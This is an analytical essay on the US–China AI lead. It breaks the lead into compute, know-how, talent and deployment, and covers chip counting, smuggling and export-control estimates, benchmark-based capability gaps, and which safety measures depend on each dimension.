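# The compute, algorithmic, talent and deployment parts of a national AI lead, and which safety measures depend on each

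## What a national AI lead is made of

A national AI lead is one country's advantage over another in artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies usually express it in months, and they are nearly always comparing the United States and China. Several proposals for making AI safer depend on the size of the lead. For instance, a government that believes it is ahead may think it has time to slow down, or that it can negotiate from a stronger position.

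"A national AI lead" can refer to several different quantities. In November 2026 Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put American AI models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. The same essay says China has more researchers and better coordinated efforts to bring AI into its economy. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the computing ratio at nine to one and treats that ratio, rather than a few months of research, as the real American edge. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership*, a policy paper from one of the main American developers, also describes the lead as one in computing power. On these accounts, the United States is months ahead in models, many times ahead in computing capacity and perhaps behind in researchers and deployment, so a plan that relies on "the lead" needs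 to specify which one.

### Four dimensions and one result

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Counting chips is misleading because they differ so much in processing power. Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Analysts therefore convert all chips to one reference model. A B300-equivalent, for example, is the processing power of one Nvidia B300. Some comparisons list electricity and money as separate dimensions, but both matter here mainly because they limit how many chips a country can buy and run. By Freedom Frequency's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States, but it is still badly short of compute.

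Algorithmic know-how is what developers know about turning compute into capable models. It is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. Compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, so a developer with half as many chips as its rival but twice the algorithmic efficiency has the same effective compute. Know-how spreads far more easily than chips do. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* lists gossip among researchers, moves between labs, and reconstruction from public information as ways that know-how spreads. One small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

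Researchers produce the know-how, but they form a separate dimension because a country can lose either one without the other. A rival that steals a method gains an existing technique, while a team that emigrates can go on to invent new ones.

Deployment, or diffusion, is the use of AI across firms, government and the military. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Jeffrey Ding distinguishes a state's capacity to produce new advances from its capacity to spread and adopt them, and argues that debates about China focus too much on the first. Ding finds China weak at adoption. However, SAN's 2026 news explainer, *The US is winning the AI race*, reports that AI rollout in Chinese manufacturing has reached 67%, nearly double the American rate. So even which country leads in deployment is disputed. A country may also be spreading another country's AI. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S.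 chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind the American advantage in chips and cloud services also serves Chinese models.

The lead that most people quote in months is the capability gap, the time between the release of the leader's best model and the follower's release of one with equal measured ability. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an average gap of seven months for Chinese language models. The capability gap is a result of the four dimensions rather than a fifth one. Compute, know-how and researchers produce it together, and deployment contributes through revenue and experience.

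Treating the size of the gap as an ingredient of the lead produces bad forecasts. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones (domestic compute, talent and data) and ones that China derives from the United States, such as smuggled chips, espionage and training on the outputs of American models. Two followers could each be seven months behind, one relying mostly on its own resources and the other mostly on copying. If the leader stopped, the first would keep advancing at about the same pace, while the second would soon run out of things to copy. A planner can't tell from the size of today's gap which kind of follower is behind.

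A narrow capability gap also does not imply a narrow compute gap. RAND's commentary compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or sell them widely. Similarly, a country with a fraction of its rival's chips can concentrate them on a single model, but it will have fewer left for trying other approaches, supporting other companies and serving customers.

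### What chips are for, and how models get out

Developers use compute for training, for experiments and for serving users. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, using a great deal of data, until its outputs improve. Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (CSET, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early text generator. OpenAI gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, and ran high-performance computers for days to set around 175 billion parameters. The finished parameters are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

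Experiments are the runs in which researchers test ideas before committing to a large run, and much of a lab's know-how comes from them. Serving users, or inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. The split among these uses can be lopsided, and it can change from one month to the next because the same chips can do research or serve users. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a sample disclosure for an AI company in which 64% of the compute goes to research on making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a country's total compute is a poor guide to how fast it is advancing the frontier.

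Rivals can steal a model's weights, which gives them a finished model, or its algorithmic secrets, which help them build the next one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a defence of the group's forecast scenario, treats the two thefts separately. In the scenario, China attempts both but does not fully close the gap because it lacks enough compute. Rivals can also use distillation, which requires no break-in. They send a stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers, which passes on part of its ability. Heim told Ostrovsky that the performance gap would probably be bigger without distillation.

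Export controls are legal limits on what a country's firms may sell abroad, and they are the main American tool for preserving the compute lead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) dates controls on chipmaking equipment for China to as early as 2019 and controls on AI chips to 2022, with tightening in each of the three following years. Two ways round the controls are smuggling and remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre in another country. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), a recent US Commerce Department rule closes the loophole that had allowed such rentals. A measure of China's compute that counts only chips in China misses any that its firms rented abroad.

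The "recursive" in that title refers to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Rhodium Group describes a spectrum. At one end, labs use AI to write code and make chips run more efficiently, as they have for years. At the other, models would build their successors with no human intervention, which Rhodium thinks is not yet possible but may be getting close. Recursive self-improvement makes two of the four dimensions, compute and talent, harder to separate. Parrack argues that as AI takes over research tasks, more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel, so a country rich in chips could make up for a shortage of scientists.

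### Turning a ratio into time

Compute comes as a ratio and the capability gap in months. To compare them one needs a conversion:

lag in years = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the ratio is the leader's quantity divided by the follower's, and the growth factor, g, is how many times larger the leader's quantity becomes each year. This means that t years ago the leader's quantity was smaller by a factor of g^t. The follower's lag is the t at which the leader had what the follower has now, so g^t equals the ratio, and taking logarithms gives the formula. For example, a twofold advantage in a quantity that doubles every year is a lag of one year.

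The time lag implied by a compute lead depends as much on how fast the leader's stock grows as on the ratio between the two stocks. With a ninefold lead, the lag is ln 9 / ln 3, or two years, if the leader's stock triples every year, and about 3.2 years if it doubles. A lag figure is therefore incomplete without the growth rate behind it.

The same rule converts a lag into a ratio, which equals the annual growth factor raised to the power of the lag in years. A seven-month lag in a quantity that triples yearly corresponds to a ratio of 3^(7/12), or about 1.9. This is smaller than the ninefold figure, which describes all the chips in a country, while the seven-month lag describes its single best model. Concentration, distillation and good engineering account for the difference, but the formula does not give the share due to each.

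The lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but people often misread it as a forecast of when the follower will catch up. If both countries grow at the same rate, a follower that is two years behind stays two years behind. The lag gives the time to catch up only if the leader stops growing, and then the formula should use the follower's growth factor instead of the leader's. Another common mistake is to apply the rule to quantities that grow slowly or have no constant growth factor. In a workforce that grows 10% a year, a twofold lead in researchers converts to a lag of more than seven years, which reflects slow growth more than the size of the lead. Adoption rates cannot exceed 100%, so they have no constant growth factor. For deployment, it is better to compare the dates when the two countries reached the same share of firms using AI.

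### Earlier ways of dividing the lead

Researchers were splitting national AI strength into parts before the current models existed. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) built an index of AI potential from four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector. For each driver, Ding used measurable proxies, such as the share of world semiconductor production or the number of AI experts, expressed them as percentages of the world total, and averaged them. The index is the unweighted average of the four results.

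| Driver | China | United States | US score divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 | 8.0 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 | 2.2 |
| Commercial sector | 25.9 | 41.1 | 1.6 |
| Index | 17 | 33 | 1.9 |

The average score put China's AI capability at about half of America's. This ratio of 1.9 doesn't show that the United States was eight times ahead in hardware and well behind in data. The average also depends on weights that nobody could justify, since experts did not agree on how much each driver mattered. Ding calculated that data would have to count for more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to come out equal (the scores in the table give a factor of about 5.2).

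The choice of proxy can reverse a result. Within the index's commercial driver, American firms received 43.4% of the world's investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016 and Chinese firms 6.6%, but in 2017 Chinese start-ups received 48% of global equity funding and American ones 38%. Ding called the index a first cut, which seems right.

Buchanan's triad is simpler. It holds that data, algorithms and computing power together make modern machine learning work, and CSET published it in 2020 as a guide for policymakers. As an account of what goes into a model it is still sound. A national lead involves more than that, however, and the triad has no separate place for the people who write the algorithms or for the economy that uses the result. (Scott Alexander's version, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, does include applications, along with compute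 and models.)

Both older schemes treat data as a separate category, while the four dimensions above put it under know-how. One reason is that raw data is largely available to everyone. Adamson, Khan and colleagues, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, note that Chinese companies have the same access as American ones to public internet data. Another reason is that the data that sets developers apart increasingly takes know-how to make. China's data lead in 2018 was measured by its number of mobile users, which has little to do with how well a developer can filter text or design practice tasks for a model. Ding already acknowledged that data might matter less in future, because later algorithms might need less ready-made data.

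SAN argues, however, that looser privacy rules give Chinese companies large amounts of behavioural data, just as American developers begin to run out of good public text. If this data turned out to determine which models were best, it would deserve its own row again. For now, it probably matters more for particular products than for frontier models.

### What it means for a safety measure to rest on a lead

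Three safety measures are commonly said to depend on a national lead. The first is a pause, or its milder version, pacing, in which a country deliberately runs frontier research below full speed while still using the AI it has. Pause capacity is how long it could do this before a rival caught up. The second is lab security, which means protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft. The third is negotiating leverage, the ability to get a rival to accept terms because it would lose something by refusing. A lead alone achieves none of these. Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argues in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that leadership in compute gives the United States time but does not provide safety.

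A safety measure rests on a dimension of the lead if losing that dimension alone would make the measure fail. Suppose a country plans to pause frontier research for nine months. It has four times its rival's compute and twice its algorithmic efficiency, so it has eight times the effective compute. If the rival's effective compute grows fourfold a year, the rival needs ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5 years to catch up, which gives the country a pause capacity of 18 months. If the rival steals every algorithmic secret, the ratio drops to four and the capacity to 12 months, which is still enough for the planned pause. If the rival instead matches the country's compute without getting the secrets, the ratio drops to two and the capacity to six months, which is too short. The pause therefore rests on compute but not on know-how, even though know-how contributed to the original 18 months.

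The answer depends on the plan as much as on the country. If the same government had wanted a 15-month pause, either loss would have made it impossible, so the pause would have depended on both dimensions. The test also treats the dimensions separately, though they tend to change together in practice. Freedom Frequency observes that Chinese researchers go to the United States partly because more compute is available there, so a country that lost its advantage in chips could expect to lose some of its scientists too.

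## Measuring the lead in chips and compute

The size of a compute lead depends on the unit used to compare different chips, whose chips are counted, whether the count includes all the chips a country has or only those it added this year, and whether it measures processing power or memory bandwidth. People who quote a lead of seven or nine to one usually don't state these choices. A December 2026 report by Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan compares the United States and China in several of these ways, and its projections for the end of 2026 range from about 6 to 1 up to 11 to 1.

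### The unit

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, usually counts compute in H100-equivalents. Its 2026 report on chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale*, defines the unit by how many 8-bit operations a chip performs per second relative to Nvidia's H100. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Shorter numbers are faster to process but less exact. Pilz and Khan count in B300-equivalents. By Nvidia's specifications, a B300 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so 100,000 B300-equivalents are roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents. But the conversion depends on the bit length. The H100 has no special mode for 4-bit numbers, and a B300 working at 4 bits is more than seven times as fast as an H100 working at 8 bits. It helps to check that two estimates use the same bit length before comparing them.

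Weighting chips by processing power changes measured trends as well as totals. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips rose about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to roughly 800,000. Their combined processing power doubled over the same period because more of them were stronger chips.

### Whose compute

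The simplest method is to count the chips located in each country. Pilz and Khan project an American lead of 11 to 1 on this measure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), using Epoch AI's tracking, report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or roughly 7 to 1. Dan Wang also quotes a sevenfold lead. The 11 to 1 figure is probably higher partly because it is a projection for the end of the year, while the 7 to 1 figure adds up past deliveries.

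Counting by user assigns each chip to the country of the company using it, wherever the chip is. On this basis, Pilz and Khan's ratio falls from 11:1 to 8.1:1, mainly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. If the American total stayed the same, rented chips would have to add about 36% to China's compute to cause this drop.

The third method counts only the leading developers, because they train the frontier models. For the top five developers in each country, Pilz and Khan project a ratio of 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. That interval is wider than the gap between the location and user figures, so the choice between those two matters less than it seems to.

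A top-five total also hides large differences between companies. Pilz and Khan put Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, at about 350,000 B300-equivalents and DeepSeek at about 35,000. This roughly tenfold gap is as large as the gap between the two countries' top fives. In Epoch AI's unit, Seed has around 800,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than the American lab xAI had at the end of 2025. Anyone who treats DeepSeek as typical of China because its models are well known abroad will badly underestimate what the best-supplied Chinese developer can do.

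Counting compute by location best shows what a government could inspect, requisition or switch off. Counting it by user better shows what work a country's companies can do today. In a race to train the next frontier model, the leading developers' compute matters most.

### Stock or yearly additions

A country's stock is every working chip it has, and its additions are the chips it obtained in a given year. The ratio between two countries' stocks can be very different from the ratio between their additions. The American think tank IFP estimated that in 2026 the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China if Washington banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If Washington instead allowed sales of the B30A, an Nvidia chip proposed for the Chinese market, the ratio of additions would drop below four.

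Additions matter so much because the stock grows so fast. If a stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of the chips at the end of the year are new. Suppose the United States starts with seven units of compute and China with one, and the American stock grows by 10.5 units to 17.5 over the year. If export policy lets China obtain a thirty-first as much as the United States adds, China ends the year with 1.34 units and the ratio rises from 7 to 13. If it lets China obtain a quarter as much, China ends with about 3.6 units and the ratio falls to 4.8.

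For a plan that starts soon, such as a pause next month, the relevant figure is the stock of chips each country already has. Additions give early warning of how that stock will change. The usual mistake is to quote the ratio of the two countries' additions, which can be very large, as if it were the ratio of their stocks.

### Processing power or memory bandwidth

Processing power is how many calculations a chip can do per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast it can move data between its memory and its processing units. To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text, so bandwidth often limits how fast it can serve users. Large training runs process a lot of text at once, so they depend more on processing power. Bandwidth also matters for training, however, because a growing part of training consists of having the model attempt tasks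 and learn from the results, and the model generates text in the same way during those attempts.

When Pilz and Khan compare bandwidth, the lead shrinks to 6.2 to 1. The H20 shows how that can happen. Nvidia designed it to comply with earlier export controls, which limited processing power, and it has about 15% of the H100's processing power but about 20% more memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to around 220,000 H100s in processing power. That implies roughly 1.5 million chips, which would equal about 1.75 million H100s in memory bandwidth, eight times the figure for processing power.

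An analyst estimating how many AI agents China could run should start with the bandwidth ratio, but processing power is the better guide for a large training run.

### Where China's compute comes from

China gets AI compute from legal imports, domestic chips, smuggling and chips rented abroad. The first two are the easiest to measure. Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and domestic chips had supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

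China's legal chip imports depend on both the US and Chinese governments. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of it. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), opened a route to export licences for Nvidia's H200, an upgraded H100. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

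The 50% cap applies to each product separately, so it allows China less than half as much new compute as the United States, because American customers are also buying newer chips that China cannot. The H200 that China could buy is still useful. IFP found that at the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters relied mainly on chips of its generation. IFP argues in a separate analysis that the H200 competes with leading American chips for scarce manufacturing capacity, so sales to China would also leave less supply for American buyers. If the United States has ten units of compute and China has one, selling China another unit made with spare capacity reduces the ratio to 5 to 1. If that unit would otherwise have gone to an American buyer, the ratio falls to 4.5 to 1.

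A licence policy permits sales but does not guarantee them, so it would be a mistake to count the maximum permitted sales in an estimate of China's compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the policy's effect on shipments uncertain.

China produces many AI chips, but their combined processing power is small compared with Nvidia's output. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), is deliberately generous in assuming that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would have about 5% of the processing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Lennart Heim estimates that three of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips match one Nvidia B200. At that ratio, two million 910Cs come to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is less than Google's TPU programme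 received in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

China lags partly because export controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, on an older manufacturing process. David Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as China's best. Chinese hardware has improved on several measures, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI expects the gap to last at least through this decade.

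Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first scales up known cases of diversion, in which chips leave the legal supply chain, to account for undetected cases, and gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each one sells, and gives a median of about 700,000.

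Both methods rely on thin evidence. Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90% of the diversion that Epoch AI could list, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. One of the schemes involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of all diversion is discovered, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. For the grey market, it follows CNAS in assuming that a vendor might sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

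Other estimates of chip smuggling agree more closely on the number of chips than on their total computing power. A ChinaTalk analyst put the cumulative total at 378,000 chips, while Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 is 23% higher. In H100-equivalents, the gap grows to 47% (452,000 against 663,000) because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, adds trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. These may include some of the same chips, so adding them to the total could count some chips twice.

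Uncertainty about smuggling alone can change the estimated American lead by a factor of two. The table below assumes an American stock of 14.4 million H100-equivalents (72% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025) and adds different amounts of smuggled compute to China's 1.2 million.

| Smuggled compute (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Smuggled share | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
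| None | 1.2 million | 0% | 12 to 1 |
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.5 million | 19% | 9.7 to 1 |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 35% | 7.7 to 1 |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 million | 57% | 5.1 to 1 |

These figures exclude remote access, for which the evidence is even weaker. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could rent at most about 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the 20 million sold and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't offer cloud services, and what American frontier labs have reserved. The amount Chinese companies actually rent could be far lower, but even a tenth of the maximum would be 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for smuggling. If those chips were in third countries, the lead in the table's median case would fall from 7.7 to 5.2.

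### What the November 2026 rule changes

Until recently, most of this renting was legal. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia that no one could legally ship to it in China. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the shipment restrictions.

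The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs controls the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places count too, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary. The requirement also applies if a data centre switches to serving such customers after the chips arrive.

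"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. That is far fewer than a frontier training run uses, but enough for many experiments. Data centres that operate as one linked system count together. A Chinese company could perhaps stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected providers. It could use them to serve customers or run small tests, but could hardly train a very large model on them.

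A second part of the rule targets smuggling. BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. That exemption could matter for ByteDance, whose largest products depend on such systems. Regulators may find it hard to tell from outside what a rented chip is being used for.

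The rule should mainly bring the user count closer to the location count. It took effect on 19 November 2026, but data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If Chinese companies then lost all their rented compute and nothing else changed, Pilz and Khan's ratio of 8.1 to 1 would rise to 11 to 1. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, that would add only about four months to the American lead. The effect could be smaller, since BIS can grant licences and some renters will find ways round the rule. It could also be larger if American companies took over the freed chips.

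### From a ratio to years

The formula from the previous section, ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor), turns these ratios into time. At 2.5-fold growth, Pilz and Khan's projections give the following lags:

| What they count | US lead, end of 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chips located in each country | 11 to 1 | 2.6 years |
| Chips used by each country's companies | 8.1 to 1 | 2.3 years |
| Top five developers | 10 to 1 (6 to 18) | 2.5 years (2.0 to 3.2) |

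Epoch AI measures growth in both chip sales and the total stock of computing power. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the rate was roughly sixfold in 2023. The rate could change again, because the latest data end before Nvidia had recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports 2.6-fold growth in the total stock and 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run AI agents. Agent capacity grows faster because newer chips are better at that work by more than their raw speed suggests.

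| Question | Yearly growth factor | Lag for a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| When did the US have China's present stock? | 2.6 | 2.4 years |
| When did the US add as much per year as China does now? | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| When could the US run as many agents as China can now? | 4.6 | 1.5 years |
| When was the largest US training run as big as China's is now? | 5 | 1.4 years |

The last factor is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training compute for frontier language models has grown since 2020.

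Each row's lag applies only to a tenfold lead in the quantity that row measures. Pilz and Khan's 10 to 1 is a ratio of processing power, so it belongs with the 2.5 or 2.6 rate, which gives a lag of about two and a half years. Using the 4.6 rate gives 1.5 years, but that would be right only if the United States could also run ten times as many agents. It might be able to run more, because it has most of the newest chips, or fewer, because the bandwidth ratio is lower. The 1.5 years is therefore a rough figure until someone measures the two countries' agent capacity directly.

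Comparing individual sites provides a partial check on the lag. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 14-to-1 ratio between the two sites implies a lag of about 2.2 years. Counting back from November 2026 gives late summer 2024, when Colossus 1 set the record with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The result is close to the lag for the top five developers, but one pair of sites is not conclusive evidence.

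### Common errors

The most basic error is counting chips without weighting them by performance, as with Huawei's two million. Smuggling figures are especially prone to this error because journalists often report them in chips or dollars. A billion dollars buys very different amounts of compute depending on the chip model and the black-market markup.

Another error is to treat announced data centres as finished ones. Epoch AI lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, or some 640,000 per gigawatt. If a Chinese province announced a two-gigawatt campus but had only 0.3 gigawatts running, an analyst who converted the announcement at that rate would add 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about two thirds of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. The running part would provide about 190,000, or fewer if its chips did less work per watt.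 Counting only identified sites, on the other hand, underestimates the total. Epoch AI's database of 86 sites covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

A country's total stock of AI chips is much larger than the number one training run needs, though people also confuse the two. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that, so one chip completes about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. The run would therefore need around 160,000 H100s for three months, which is about 1% of the American stock at the end of 2025 and less than 9% of the Chinese stock.

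A country with an eighth of its rival's chips could therefore match a run of that size, if one developer could get enough of them. By Pilz and Khan's figures, Seed could do it in under three weeks with all its chips, while DeepSeek would need all of its chips for about six months, leaving none for experiments or customers.

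## Measuring the lead in models and know-how

Algorithmic know-how consists of code, training recipes and experimental results. Companies keep most of it secret, so analysts can't count it the way they count chips. They infer it by measuring the capability gap between two countries' models, estimating how much of the gap compute can explain, and attributing the rest to know-how. Any error in the measured gap carries over into the estimate of know-how, and estimates of the gap published in 2026 range from a few weeks to about nine months.

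### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. It stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so a comparison over several years has to combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has an ability, θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty, δ, and a slope, α, which is how steeply scores rise with ability:

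expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By Epoch AI's figures, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

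The gap in months is the time between the date American models first passed a Chinese model's score and the Chinese model's release. The Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, on 16 July 2026. The American record had risen from 156.2 on 5 February (GPT-5.3 Codex) to 158.6 on 5 March (GPT-5.4 Pro), so Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The table shows the gaps for other Chinese models, calculated the same way from Epoch AI's scores.

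| Chinese model | Released | Score | American models just below and above | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
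| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The most widely quoted figure comes from an earlier version of this index, in which Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Epoch AI seems to have measured each gap from the last American model that the Chinese one matched, which gives the longer end of each range in the table. The four-month minimum, for instance, fits DeepSeek-R1, which came out 4.3 months after o1-mini. The average predates Kimi K3.

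A country's gap depends on its best model, which may not be its most famous one. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored higher, but DeepSeek got far more attention. Using DeepSeek to represent China that month would have overstated the national gap by three or four months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a gap of roughly four to seven months, even if the American scores are exactly right.

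### Five answers for one model

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier differ by a factor of four or more. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek estimated three to six months in a technical paper quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI noted that the benchmark scores DeepSeek published would put V4 level with American models only two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that V4 matched the 2.2-month-old Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

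| Basis of the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, as CAISI reads them | about 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek's own summary | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| Epoch AI's index | 8.5 to 10.4 |

CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's, but without the slopes. It ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gave each domain equal weight. On its scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance.

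Most of the disagreement comes from whether the test questions are public. V4 got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100% on a public mathematics competition. They got 44% and 78% on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, and 46% and 79% on a largely private set of abstract puzzles. A developer can tune its model to a public benchmark, or train on the questions by accident. Many public benchmarks are also old enough that every strong model scores over 90%, which leaves little room for a gap. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern with 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones.

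CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, and another evaluator might weight the five domains differently. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and V4 is even further behind on Epoch AI's index. Eight months is therefore a better estimate of V4's lag than two.

### Why a 2.7% lead can still be many months

Stanford's 2026 AI Index expresses the gap as a percentage difference in scores on Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7% (Fortune, 2026). The gap had been more than 300 points in May 2023.

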